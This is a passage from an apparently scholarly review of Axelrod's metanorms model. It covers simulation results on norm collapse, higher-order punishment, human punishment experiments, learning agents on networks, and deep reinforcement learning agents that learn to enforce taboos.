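The height of the peak near 0.005 is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. Eight collapses out of ten would be unsurprising if the true share were anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The rise from 13 to 40 percent and the fall to zero are much better supported. Nobody has fully explained the pattern, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that working out the exact relationship needs more research. Drift among tied agents can't account for the rise, since they had removed that source of drift. One plausible reason for the fall is that, when mutations are very rare, selection has time to remove each bold agent, and any lenient agents it exposes,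 before another mutation arrives.

Removing mutation does not always secure the norm. Without mutation, a population in which every agent has the same strategy can never change, as *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains, so the starting traits have a permanent effect. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the metanorms game without mutation in 50 runs of a million generations each. Vengefulness stayed high in almost every run, but in some of those runs boldness stayed high too, and agents kept defecting and punishing each other indefinitely.

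This happened when the most vengeful agents in the starting population were also bold. They outscored less vengeful agents with low boldness and took over, and no mutation could later reintroduce restraint. The outcome was settled within the first generation, so extending the run made no difference. Freezing the agents' dispositions preserves whatever the population has at that point, whether a norm or an endless feud.

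### How much the long run matters

A defender of Axelrod could reply that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo accept that this is sometimes a good reason to ignore a model's long-run behaviour, but they answer that a generation in the model has no fixed length in the real world, so nobody can say whether 100 generations is a short time or a long one. They add that a model is hardly needed to show that metanorms can delay a collapse, whereas finding out whether they can prevent one requires long runs.

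How many generations the norm needs to last depends on how fast the agents adapt. If people revised their habits once a year, 300,000 generations would be longer than any human institution has lasted, and a norm that usually held for the first few thousand would be a success. A population of programs that updated its strategies every second would reach 300,000 generations in three and a half days.

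The short-run result is solid under Axelrod's own rules, since two separate reconstructions of the game reproduced it. It is less clear whether it holds under other rules, because milder metapunishment or a random tournament quickly led to collapse. The long-run collapse rate is even less certain, because two reasonable readings of one ambiguous line in Axelrod's procedure give rates of about 70 and 13 percent. Neither number is a good basis for forecasts about real agents.

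The weakness behind the collapse depends less on these details. Metapunishment gives agents a reason to enforce a norm only when violations occur and others see how those agents respond. A group that relies on metapunishment needs some other way to keep its members willing to punish during long periods of good behaviour.

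## Must agents punish bystanders as readily as violators?

Axelrod gave each agent a single level of vengefulness, so an agent that always punishes violators also always punishes bystanders who spare them. He thought the metanorm depended on this link between the two kinds of vengefulness. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, quote his warning that "the system could unravel" without it.

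If agents could set their readiness to punish violators and bystanders separately, selection would favour agents that metapunish less. An agent that punished every violator but ignored bystanders would avoid both punishment and most of the payoff loss from enforcement. Once few agents metapunished, sparing a violator would be safe, so agents would stop punishing violators too, and defection would again yield a higher payoff than cooperation.

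If a single trait, vengefulness, governs how readily an agent punishes both violators and bystanders, the agent cannot go easier on bystanders without also sparing some violators. When a fully vengeful agent in a population with random starting traits lowers its vengefulness by one seventh, it saves about 22 points on enforcement but can expect to lose about 84 to metapunishers for sparing violators.

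Axelrod also thought the link was realistic, because the more a violation angers people, the more they probably resent others for tolerating it. But that is a correlation across kinds of violation, and the game requires one across agents, so that the agents who punish violators also punish bystanders.

### Who punishes those who fail to metapunish?

Without the link, something else has to keep agents metapunishing. A third level of enforcement could do this, with agents punishing anyone who sees a bystander spare a violator and doesn't punish the bystander. But agents can neglect the third level too, and Dasgupta and Musolesi call this regress a key limitation of metanorms.

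Axelrod's use of a single trait hides this regress without resolving it. His agents cannot punish violators while neglecting metapunishment, so nobody has to deter them from doing so.

Some real sanctions may blur the distinction between levels in a similar way. Prietula and Conway quote the sociologist James Coleman's example of investment bankers in London, who refuse to deal with anyone who has broken their code of ethics, and also with anyone who deals with such a person. The sanction is the same at both levels, and bankers could extend it to any number of further levels. Coleman thought such a system would be hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had much the same interests.

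The table below extends Axelrod's rules to a third level, with the same visibility and payoffs for punishing. It shows how many points an agent can expect to lose per generation if it punishes everything it sees at each level. In the disorderly population, traits are random and average one half. In the orderly population, every agent has a boldness of 1/7 and punishes at every level with a probability of 6/7, which only just meets Galán and colleagues' definition of an established norm.

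| What the agent punishes | Points lost in a disorderly population | Points lost in an orderly population |
|---|---|---|
| Defections | 27 | 1.6 |
| Failures to punish a defector | 130 | 0.4 |
| Failures to metapunish | 708 | 0.1 |

In the disorderly population, agents lose about five times as much payoff at each level as at the one below, because every failure to punish gives 17 or 18 other agents a chance to ignore it in turn. In the orderly population, the loss shrinks to about a quarter with each level, because several agents in a row would have to notice a failure and most of them punish what they notice. A third level would therefore be ruinous for a group trying to start a norm, but a group that already has one would lose almost nothing.

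Boyd, Richerson and Henrich base an evolutionary theory of punishment on this decline in the payoff lost by punishing. According to the summary in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004), agents who punish at higher levels are at only a slight disadvantage when most others also punish, and the advantage of living in a group with many punishers can outweigh it. Axelrod's game has no such advantage because all twenty agents belong to one group and compete only with each other, so even a small saving in payoff favours agents that neglect the higher levels.

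### Letting the two kinds of punishment evolve separately

Prietula and Conway tested the link between punishing violators and punishing bystanders. They rebuilt the metanorms game with Axelrod's 20 agents and his payoffs, then added a version in which a third trait, metavengeance, set the probability of punishing bystanders. They ran each version 100 times, for 1,000 generations per run.

The norm against defection emerged in both versions, and boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly between them. In the separated version, metavengeance ended about 40 percent lower than vengefulness. Prietula and Conway conclude that the metanorm does not need the link between the two, and that agents enforce the norm more efficiently without it. Separation made more difference in their runs with two groups of unequal power.

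Agents can punish bystanders less readily than violators, as long as an agent still expects to lose more by sparing a violator than by punishing one. The mildest violators have a boldness of 1/7, and the violations of theirs that others see have an average visibility of about 9.5 percent. An agent that spares such a violator can expect to lose about 15 points if everyone always punishes bystanders, compared with 2 points for punishing the violator. Metavengeance could therefore average as little as 0.13 before an agent would expect to lose less by sparing the violator.

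The claim about efficiency is weaker because Prietula and Conway base it on how likely agents are to metapunish, which is a poor measure of how many points they save. In the orderly population in the table, agents so rarely catch a bystander sparing a violator that cutting metavengeance by 40 percent would save them only about an eighth of a point per generation.

The lower level of metavengeance may not be an adaptation. When nearly everyone punishes violators, selection barely acts on metavengeance, and mutation pulls the average of a trait under little selection towards one half. If vengefulness settled at around 0.85, metavengeance 40 percent lower would be about 0.5, roughly what mutation alone would produce.

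### Would the norm last without the link?

Four years earlier, Galan and Izquierdo had argued that a norm without the link was unlikely to survive in the long run. They expected that agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would outscore those that enforced it. They did not simulate this, and Prietula and Conway's direct test appears to contradict them.

But 1,000 generations is too short to settle the matter. Prietula and Conway stopped there because their results varied by less than 5 percent by then, but populations in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations took around 300,000 generations to approach collapse, even with the link. Run length could therefore explain the disagreement, although neither pair ran a population without the link for long enough to find out. The two programs also differed in how agents reproduced. Prietula and Conway let offspring combine one successful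 agent's boldness with another's vengefulness, whereas Galan and Izquierdo copied each parent's whole strategy.

The payoffs suggest that Galan and Izquierdo were right to expect trouble, but that it would probably start by chance. In the orderly population, an agent that never metapunishes outscores one that always does by less than 0.4 points per generation, and the two score the same when nobody defects. Selection this weak would take a long time to undermine the metanorm.

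Random drift could do it sooner, because without the link metavengeance can fall while vengefulness stays high and everyone still obeys the norm. With the link, willingness to metapunish can fall only if willingness to punish violators falls too, and selection resists that whenever agents see enough violations. Without it, if average metavengeance happened to drop below about 0.13, selection would start to favour agents that spared mild violators, though mutation would tend to push metavengeance back up towards one half. How long the norm would last without the link is therefore an open question, which a few long simulations could answer.

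### Linking punishment to cooperation

*Evolution of Norms without Metanorms* (Yamagishi and Takahashi, 1994) proposed a different link. According to Galan and Izquierdo, its model resembles Axelrod's but ties vengefulness to cooperation, so the agents who refrain from defecting also punish. If this link is strict, no agent can cooperate without punishing, so second-order free riding cannot arise.

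Suppose Axelrod's norms game included this link, so that an agent's boldness was always 1 minus its vengefulness, and everyone started out fully vengeful and never defected. A mutant with a vengefulness of 6/7 would then have a boldness of 1/7. It would defect now and then, the others would punish it, and it would end each generation about 4.6 points behind them. Selection would therefore act against a loss of vengefulness even when nobody else defects, whereas Axelrod's metanorm leaves vengefulness free to drift in such a population.

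The link would not restore cooperation in a population where it had already collapsed. A lone punisher there would still lose points by punishing everyone else, and would also give up the gains from defecting. The link also depends on cooperators being willing to lose points to punish others. A designer could build that willingness into an artificial agent, but Prietula and Conway treat it as independent of cooperation and point out that even agents who defect can give up points to punish others.

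### Do people punish those who fail to punish?

Cinyabuguma and colleagues had 128 undergraduates at Brown University play a public goods game in groups of four for 18 periods. Students could pay 25 cents, in the experiment's own currency, to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar. After every third period, they learned how much each person had punished low, average and high contributors, and could then punish one another again at the same price. Depending on the version, they saw the records of only their own group or of all 16 people in the session.

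In the first version, 64 percent of students used this second-order punishment at least once, compared with 48 percent in the other. But students who had punished others received more of it than those who had not. In the version limited to their own group, students lost an extra 29 cents for each dollar they had taken from low contributors, and 86 cents for each dollar they had taken from high contributors. Students showed some support for cooperation by penalising the punishment of high contributors more heavily. But they also penalised people for punishing low contributors, which is the opposite of a metanorm because it discourages enforcement of the norm.

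The students who lost money in this way also punished low contributors less afterwards. The published version, *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006), found that, overall, the second stage raised contributions and efficiency only slightly, and not significantly.

This is good evidence that people will not necessarily use second-order punishment to uphold a metanorm when they can, but weaker evidence that they don't mind when others fail to punish. In the version covering the whole session, nobody could tell whether a student who had not punished anyone had ignored free riders or never met one.

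Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, ran three experiments in which people could punish and reward each other. Participants neither rewarded people who punished defectors nor punished people who failed to do so. They also did not think better of punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. But they did reward people who rewarded cooperators, and they punished people who failed to do so. So people will enforce a norm about enforcement, but in these experiments that norm was to reward cooperators rather than punish defectors.

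More recent work has found people punishing bystanders who were not victims of the violation. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, cite two earlier studies in which an outside observer punished a witness for letting a violation pass. Their own experiment involved 516 people at two universities, one in Newcastle, England, and the other in Sonipat, India.

Two players each started with 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. If both sent the points, each ended with 72. A player who kept them while the other sent ended with 88 and left the other with 24. Witnesses who had no stake in the game could then give up 1 point to deduct 3 from either player. Some groups had one witness and others had three, and in some of the groups with three, the witnesses could then punish one another.

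In the UK, each witness punished defectors less often when there were two other witnesses, as second-order free riding predicts. When witnesses could also punish one another, they punished those who had failed to punish a defector or had punished a cooperator. Each witness then punished defectors about as much as a lone witness did. Their combined punishment was enough to cancel the expected gain from defecting against a cooperator.

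However, players did not cooperate significantly more as a result. Cooperation was 67 percent with one witness, 81 percent with three, and 63 percent with three who could punish one another. Each player made only one decision, before any punishment, so the experiment could not show whether players would have learned to cooperate.

In India, witnesses also punished those who had failed to punish a defector, but they did not single out those who had punished a cooperator. They punished less overall, and defecting was still profitable. Kamei and colleagues chose the two countries because family ties were historically looser in Britain than in India, and earlier research associates looser ties with a greater willingness to punish on behalf of strangers. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this explanation. The study covered only one university in each country, so the difference could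 also be between the two student bodies rather than the two countries.

The method may have made punishing bystanders look more common than it is. Witnesses decided how to treat one another in 30 scenarios without knowing which one or two were real. A point of punishment in a scenario therefore cost them about a fifteenth of a point on average, so they could express disapproval cheaply. Still, they risked some of their own money, unlike the Turkana subjects in Mathew's study.

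Revenge may explain the difference from the Brown experiment, where students who had lost money to a punisher could strike back. In Newcastle and Sonipat, no witness had suffered from the defection or from another witness's first round of punishment. Kamei and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, higher-order punishment undermined cooperation when only the targets of punishment could use it, but increased cooperation when everyone could punish everyone else. Axelrod's game leaves out retaliation, which human enforcers often face.

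## Can agents learn to enforce from their own payoffs, seeing only their neighbours?

Axelrod's simulation compares the scores of all twenty agents, deletes the worst performers and copies the best. Nobody can do this in a peer-to-peer network, where users exchange files directly and no operator controls them all. Each agent has to change its own behaviour. It usually cannot find out what the others gained or how they decide, and it sees only what happens among the agents it deals with. Between 2011 and 2017, Samhar Mahmoud, Nathan Griffiths, Jeroen Keppens, Michael Luck and their co-authors replaced Axelrod's evolution with learning to suit such networks. In their usual example, a violator downloads files without sharing any, which saves it bandwidth and slows down everyone else's downloads.

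### Copying successful agents

The smallest change is to keep the same twenty agents throughout and let poor performers copy a better performer's strategy. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* reports two versions, both with Axelrod's payoffs. Each step consists of four chances to defect followed by learning, so it corresponds to one of Axelrod's generations.

In the first version, agents copied whichever agent had the highest score. The norm was in place after 100 steps but had collapsed after a million. The highest scorer is often lucky. It may, for example, have spared a violator when no other agent was looking. When the others copy it, vengefulness falls, and the next top scorer is a bold agent that nobody punished. Mahmoud and his co-authors compare this to an exam in which one student cheats unseen and gets the best mark. If the whole class cheats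 next time, many will be caught.

In the second version, each poor performer copied an agent picked at random from all those with above-average scores. A lucky strategy was then only one of several that agents might copy, and the norm still held in every run after a million steps.

Both versions kept another unrealistic feature of Axelrod's game. An agent could punish a bystander for ignoring a violation that the agent itself had not seen. When only agents that had seen the original violation could metapunish, copying the better performers no longer sustained the norm, which collapsed in every run of a million steps.

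The payoffs help explain why. Under Axelrod's rules, an agent that spares a violator can expect to lose 162SV points, where S is the violation's visibility and V is average vengefulness. If a metapunisher has to see both the violation and the failure to punish it, each with probability S, the expected loss falls to 162S²V. When everyone is fully vengeful, sparing a violator whose boldness is 1/7 loses an agent about 15 points on average under Axelrod's rules, but only about 1.7 under the stricter rule. Punishing the violator would lose it 2 points. So once only violators with low boldness remain, metapunishment under the stricter rule gives agents almost no reason to punish them.

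### Learning from one's own scores

Copying also requires agents to read each other's strategies. In *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod’s Model* (2011), Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues removed this requirement with a rule that lets agents learn from their own results.

Mahmoud and colleagues decided against standard Q-learning because it carries old rewards forward and always picks the action with the best score, whereas Axelrod's agents choose actions probabilistically. A related method, policy hill climbing, adjusts probabilities, but after every action. An agent can punish dozens of times in a round and has only four chances to defect, so its vengefulness would change much faster than its boldness. They therefore let agents learn once per round.

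During the round, each agent keeps three separate scores:

- The defection score rises by 3 points each time the agent defects and falls by 9 each time another agent punishes it for defecting.
- The punishment score falls by 2 each time the agent punishes a violator or a bystander.
- The punishment-omission score falls by 9 each time another agent metapunishes it.

The agent's total is the sum of these scores, minus a point for every defection by someone else. If its total is at or above the population's average, it changes nothing. If its total is below average, there is a 1 percent chance that it explores by adopting a random boldness and vengefulness. This exploration rate of 0.01 takes the place of mutation. Otherwise, the agent follows two rules:

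- Boldness falls by 1/7 if the defection score is negative, and rises by 1/7 if not.
- Vengefulness falls by 1/7 if the punishment score is lower than the punishment-omission score, and rises by 1/7 if not.

Both traits stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent with a boldness of 5/7 and a vengefulness of 3/7 defects three times and is punished four times, for a defection score of 9 − 36 = −27. It also loses 4 points by punishing two violators and 18 points from two metapunishments. If its total is below average, its boldness falls to 4/7 and its vengefulness rises to 4/7.

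With this rule, the norm was in place at the end of all 1,000 runs of a million steps, even though agents could metapunish only if they had seen the original violation. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the small adjustments agents make as they learn. If one agent happens to adopt a very low vengefulness, the others may lower theirs slightly, but they remain vengeful enough to punish it and push its vengefulness back up.

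The published pseudocode suggests another reason why the agents stay willing to punish, which is that they stop learning once everyone complies. Only agents with below-average scores can explore or learn. If nobody has any boldness, everyone scores 0, so nobody is below average and nothing changes. This prevents the random drift that wore down vengefulness during quiet periods in the evolutionary game.

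The rule is biased against enforcement because it compares total losses without adjusting for how often the agent punished. Suppose an agent sees ten violations, punishes nine and receives one metapunishment for sparing the tenth. Its punishment score is −18 and its punishment-omission score is −9, so it would lower its vengefulness if its total score was below average. Yet it lost 9 points by sparing the tenth violator and would have lost only 2 by punishing it.

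These agents also need to know the population's average score, which is hard to obtain in a network with no central authority. The designer tells them how many points came from defecting, from punishing and from failing to punish, and which trait to adjust in response. Deep reinforcement learning agents usually have to work this out from a single stream of reward. As in Axelrod's game, the designer decides what counts as a violation.

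### Rings and small worlds

*Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) placed these learners on networks. A defection now harmed only the defector's neighbours, the agents linked to it, and only they could see or punish the defection. To metapunish a bystander, an agent needed links to both the bystander and the violator, although the published pseudocode checks only the link to the bystander. Agents compared their scores with their neighbours' average instead of the population's.

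The simplest network was a ring of 51 agents, each linked to the same number of nearest agents on either side. Mahmoud and colleagues varied this number from 1 to 25, where every agent is linked to every other, and ran each version ten times for a million steps. The third column of the table gives the average number of agents linked to both a violator and a given bystander.

| Neighbours on each side | Total neighbours | Potential metapunishers per bystander | Final boldness | Final vengefulness |
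|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Fairly low | Fairly low |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Almost 0 | Higher, but too low for an established norm |
| 13 | 26 | 18 | Almost 0 | Higher still |
| 19 | 38 | 28 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Two neighbours on each side were enough to keep boldness near zero. Vengefulness rose with the number of links and levelled off only at about 15 neighbours on each side, when each agent was linked to more than half of the others. In a sparse ring, an agent that spares a violator can easily escape metapunishment because few agents could catch it. Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues had already found the same pattern in *Norm Establishment via Metanorms in Network Topologies*, in runs of only 1,000 steps, so it does not need long runs to appear.

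When each agent had three neighbours on each side, boldness and vengefulness ended at almost the same levels in every population from 51 to 1,001 agents. Mahmoud and colleagues had expected larger rings to have more trouble establishing the norm, because each agent would be linked to a smaller share of the population. They conclude that the norm depends on how much punishment an agent's neighbours could impose on it, which they call "potential peer pressure". Adding agents to the ring doesn't change this, because each agent still has six neighbours.

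This changes in a small-world network, where links to random agents replace some of the ring's links without changing the total number. As Mahmoud and colleagues rewired more links, vengefulness fell, but boldness stayed close to zero. Population size now mattered too. With five neighbours on each side before rewiring, size had little effect when each link had a 20 percent chance of being rewired, but at 40 percent or more, larger populations ended up less vengeful.

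Mahmoud and colleagues explain that agents with distant links have to help establish the norm in several neighbourhoods at once, and lose more points by punishing. Counting the potential metapunishers suggests a simpler explanation, which is that hardly anyone can see both a violation and a bystander's failure to punish it when links are random. In a ring with five neighbours on each side, two linked agents have an average of six neighbours in common. If all the links are random, they have about two in a population of 51 and about 0.1 in a population of 1,001. This explanation fits Galán and colleagues' finding that the norm does better on networks with more triangles of linked agents.

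Agents can still have good reason not to defect when their neighbours are only mildly vengeful. An agent with ten neighbours, each with a vengefulness of 0.3, can expect to lose 27S points to punishment when it defects, where S is visibility. This loss exceeds the 3 points it gains by defecting if S is above about 11 percent.

### Why highly connected agents break the mechanism

In the rings, every agent has the same number of neighbours, and rewiring changes this only modestly. Many real networks are much more unequal, so Mahmoud and colleagues turned to scale-free networks, in which a few agents, called hubs, have very many links and the rest have very few. They generated 1,000 of these networks, each with 1,000 agents. Five agents in each network were hubs, and the other 995, which they call outliers, had at least two links and usually no more than four.

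After a million steps, average boldness and vengefulness were still near the middle of their range in every run, about where they had started. The hubs learned not to defect because so many neighbours punished them when they did. But they also saw many violations, and lost so many points by punishing them that they lowered their vengefulness. Their many neighbours then metapunished them for sparing violators, so they raised it again, and it kept moving up and down around the middle.

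The outliers mostly did not learn. Agents revise their strategies only when they score below their neighbours' average, and the hubs' heavy losses pulled that average down. Suppose an outlier scores −40 and has two neighbours, a hub that scores −600 and another outlier that scores −20. The neighbours' average is −310, so the first outlier keeps its strategy, however bold or lenient it is. Because nearly all the agents were outliers, the population's average strategy barely changed.

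Mahmoud and colleagues first tried removing the comparison, so that every agent learned from its own scores after every round. This made matters worse, and the norm collapsed in every run. The outliers were now learning, but they had so few neighbours that they were seldom metapunished, so they learned to stop punishing. The hubs' vengefulness never rose above the middle of the range, which was too low to deter outliers from defecting.

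When agents could see everything their neighbours did, instead of seeing each act only with some probability, all the runs ended with low boldness but also low vengefulness. The hubs became very vengeful at first, because their neighbours now noticed every violation they left unpunished, and this helped teach the outliers not to defect. But the hubs lost too many points by punishing to stay that vengeful.

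### Matching the size of the change to the size of the loss

The change that worked was replacing the fixed learning step with a variable one. Under the original rule, an agent lowers its vengefulness by 1/7 whether it loses 2 points or 2,000 by punishing. Mahmoud and colleagues made 1/7 the maximum change and scaled each change by the size of the gain or loss relative to the largest the agent could have had.

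For boldness, the change is

1/7 × defection score ÷ largest possible score of the same sign.

With four chances to defect per round, the highest defection score is 4 × 3 = 12, for an agent that always defects and is never punished. The lowest is 4 × (3 − 9n), for an agent with n neighbours that all punish it every time. If the score is zero, boldness stays the same. This corrects an oddity in the earlier pseudocode, which made a below-average agent bolder if it had not defected.

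For vengefulness, the size of the change is

1/7 × difference between punishment and punishment-omission scores ÷ largest possible loss.

The agent's vengefulness rises if it lost more by sparing violators than by punishing them, and falls if it lost more by punishing. The largest possible loss is 4 × 9 × n × (n − 1) from sparing and 4 × 2 × (n + m) from punishing, where m is the number of its neighbours' neighbours.

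Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate this with a hub that has 20 neighbours and an outlier that has two. Both defect twice, and the hub receives 22 punishments while the outlier receives two. The hub punishes or metapunishes 30 times. It also spares ten violators and receives two metapunishments for each one it spares. The outlier punishes or metapunishes three times and receives one metapunishment for sparing a violator.

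| | Hub | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (n) | 20 | 2 |
| Neighbours' neighbours (m) | 50 | 20 |
| Defection score | 6 − 198 = −192 | 6 − 18 = −12 |
| Lowest possible defection score | −708 | −60 |
| Change in boldness | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Punishment score | −60 | −6 |
| Punishment-omission score | −180 | −9 |
| Lowest possible punishment-omission score | −13,680 | −72 |
| Change in vengefulness | +0.001 | +0.006 |

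The hub's defection score is 16 times as bad as the outlier's, but its boldness falls only about a third more.

The last entry for the outlier differs from the printed example, which mistakenly lowers the outlier's vengefulness by 0.006. The outlier lost 6 points by punishing and 9 by failing to punish, so under the rule its vengefulness should rise by 0.006.

The scaling also affects how easily agents lose their willingness to punish. The outlier can lose at most 72 points from sparing violators and 176 from punishing them, so for the same difference between the two scores, its vengefulness rises about 2.4 times as fast as it falls. This helps agents with few neighbours stay fairly vengeful even though others seldom metapunish them. The hub's vengefulness instead falls about 24 times as fast as it rises. In the simulations, however, hubs received so much metapunishment that their vengefulness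 usually stayed high. It dropped suddenly when one of the five hubs explored a lenient strategy, then recovered.

With this rule, every run on scale-free networks ended with low boldness and moderate vengefulness. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar results on 1,000-agent samples of three real networks: the file-sharing service Gnutella, emails at a large European institution, and trust links between users of the review site Epinions.

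They describe this outcome as the emergence of a norm, but it falls short of Galan and Izquierdo's standard of an average vengefulness of at least 5/7. In *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues report average vengefulness of between 0.4 and 0.7 under this kind of learning, so agents leave many of the violations they see unpunished. This can still be enough to deter defection. If an outlier's two neighbours see everything it does and have an average vengefulness of V, it can expect to lose 18V points by defecting, which exceeds the temptation of 3 when V is above 1/6. The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to comply on very unequal networks, but weaker evidence that they learn to enforce the norm reliably.

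The repair also relies on agents seeing what their neighbours do. Mahmoud and colleagues note that encrypted communication could prevent agents from detecting violations. Mahmoud and colleagues also assume that agents have unlimited resources for punishing, and leave open whether an agent could work out its neighbours' fixed punishment habits and exploit them.

### Learning on networks without metapunishment

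A 2015 paper on another learning model reported low boldness and tolerable vengefulness on some networks, even without metapunishment. The model placed 1,000 agents on random, small-world and scale-free networks, with about 100 neighbours per agent in the first two. Every four rounds, agents that were not doing especially well copied a neighbour whose score was well above the local average.

This may not show that metanorms are unnecessary, because the model differs from Axelrod's in two ways that make cooperation easier. Axelrod's agents compare their boldness with the probability that any given agent will see them. Agents in the 2015 model compare it with their estimate of the probability that at least one neighbour will. If each of 100 neighbours has a 1 percent chance of seeing a defection, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. At 10 percent each, it is practically certain.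 Agents may therefore refrain from defecting even when none of their neighbours would punish them.

The model also never resets the agents' scores, so others can keep copying an agent that did well early on long after its current strategy has stopped working. When the scores were reset every four rounds, as in Axelrod's game, boldness rose and vengefulness fell again, especially when agents were unlikely to see violations. Cooperation in the model therefore depended heavily on agents being unable to tell which strategies were currently successful. A norm among capable learners could not safely rely on this, because they would presumably notice that defecting had started to raise their scores.

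### Adjusting punishment to the offender

In all the versions so far, every punishment takes 9 points from its target. A designer has to choose this number in advance and could easily get it wrong. If file sharers block each violator for 30 minutes, some violators might have reformed after 10, and the network needlessly loses their contributions for the other 20. Others might find it worthwhile to keep violating the norm even after a 30-minute block.

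In *Efficient Norm Emergence*, Mahmoud and colleagues let agents set the punishment according to what they remember of the offender's recent behaviour:

punishment = basic unit × share of remembered acts that were violations × number of remembered violations.

With a basic unit of 9 points, an agent that committed one violation in its last ten acts would lose 0.9 points, while one that committed five would lose 22.5. Agents forget older acts, so punishment soon becomes lighter for an offender that reforms. Metapunishment works the same way, using the bystander's record of sparing and punishing violators.

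Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in 1,000 runs on scale-free networks, again with 1,000 agents and a million steps per run. Boldness stayed low, and average vengefulness rose from 0.4–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. In their examples, punishments started high, peaking at about 54 points for a bold outlier and 23 for a bold hub, then fell below the fixed 9. Hubs needed less punishment from each neighbour because more neighbours punished them. Metapunishments peaked at 180 points, but most were below 9.

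The norm emerged even with a basic punishment unit of 1 point, though it took longer. Reforming an agent that was reluctant to punish took around 140 metapunishments, compared with about 25 when the unit was 9. A fixed punishment of 1 point did not work, because an outlier with two neighbours gains 3 points by defecting and can lose at most 2. Letting punishment grow with repeated violations therefore saves the designer from having to guess the right amount at the start.

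Part of this advantage may arise because punishers apparently lose the same amount however severe the punishment is. The only enforcement cost listed for the experiments is 2 points. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, heavier punishments cost the punisher more. If the same were true here, hubs might again lose too much by enforcing the norm.

Adjusting punishment to the offender also requires punishers to know the offender's history. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues tested this approach with punishers who usually lack that knowledge. In this version, any of 1,000 agents could request a service from any other, and the request passed along a path of agents between them. If the provider defected, only the requester could punish it. The agents along the path could see what happened, and could metapunish the requester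 for not punishing the provider.

When punishers relied on their own memories, every run ended with both high vengefulness and high boldness. Agents punished one another but kept defecting because the punishments were too small. Each agent remembered only 20 interactions, which could cover at most about 2 percent of the other agents. With a basic unit of 1 point, an offender with one remembered violation and no other record would lose 1 point after gaining 3 by defecting.

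Mahmoud and colleagues then let the punisher ask the agents along the path what they remembered about the offender. The punisher averaged their reports and gave the result the same weight as its own experience. Boldness fell substantially, while vengefulness stayed high. The researchers assumed all the reports were truthful and did not test the effect of lying.

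## Do deep reinforcement learning agents learn to punish, and does it help them cooperate?

In the simulations so far, an agent that decides to punish always succeeds, because the program carries out the punishment. Deep reinforcement learning agents have to carry out the punishment themselves. Each one receives an image of its surroundings and chooses small movements, such as a step forward or a left turn. Before it can punish anyone, it has to learn to spot a violator, get close and aim. It also has to work out which of its actions lead others to punish it.

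Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that agents learned to avoid a poisonous food faster when their group also had a pointless rule against eating a harmless one. Their paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, expands on a 2020 preprint.

### A berry whose poison acts late

Each population had twelve agents, each with its own randomly initialized neural network. Eight agents at a time foraged for 1,000 steps in a small two-dimensional world, seeing only the area around them. An agent earned 4 points for each berry it ate, and berries regrew so quickly that agents hardly competed for them. Pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, each berry it ate earned it 1 point instead of 4.

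Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. Köster and colleagues trained populations under three sets of rules:

- With no rules, agents could eat any berry, and punishing was never profitable.
- With the important rule, pink berries were taboo. When an agent ate one, the program immediately changed its colour in the other agents' view. The violator could not see its own mark. The first agent to hit it with the beam earned a reward, and the mark disappeared.
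- With the silly rule, pink berries were taboo and so was one harmless kind of berry. Eating either produced the same mark.

| Who the beam hits | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| A marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The experimenters chose the taboos and kept them fixed during training, so these agents only had to learn to enforce and obey an existing norm. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, infer the norm from public sanctions.

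### Why prompt punishment makes learning easier

An agent that had learned the poison's effects would avoid the pink berry. The discount factor was 0.99, so a point 100 steps away counted for about 0.37 points now. If an agent eats a berry every ten steps and stays poisoned, it gains 4 points from the pink berry but incurs later losses worth about 11 points, discounted to the time of eating.

The agent has to discover this connection by trial and error. In the 100 steps before the poison takes effect, the agent eats other berries and meets other agents, and any of these events could have caused the drop in reward. Working out which earlier action led to a reward or a loss is called the credit assignment problem.

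The training method probably made it harder for agents to connect the pink berry with the harm it caused. The networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, so a sequence that included the berry ended at about the point where the harm began. An agent could connect the two only indirectly, through its estimate of future reward. Agents trained on longer sequences might have done better even without a taboo.

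When another agent punishes a violator soon after it eats a taboo berry, the 35-point loss closely follows the violation. The loss is also large enough to deter. An agent gains 4 points from a taboo berry, so eating it lowers its expected score once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 percent.

Without taboos, agents spent as much time poisoned at the end of training as at the beginning. In both conditions with taboos, they soon spent less time poisoned. After the initial learning, groups with taboos also earned more in total than groups without them, even after subtracting all losses from punishment.

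Immediate penalties do not always teach agents to comply. In *NormGym* (2026), deep Q-learning agents had to complete tasks while following a norm that they had to work out for themselves. On a familiar layout and without penalties, agents with two types of network completed the task in 98 and 100 percent of trials, but they completed it while following the norm in only 7 to 9 percent. When the environment deducted 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, they completed the task in just 11 to 16 percent of trials, and did so while following the norm in 8 to 13 percent, so the penalties mainly stopped them from completing the task. The agents failed to learn compliance even though none of them had to learn to punish.

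### What the agents learned, and in what order

Köster and colleagues' agents first learned not to punish at random. Punishing a marked agent earns 15 points and punishing an unmarked one loses 20, so an agent that cannot tell the two apart gains points overall only if more than 57 percent of its targets are marked.

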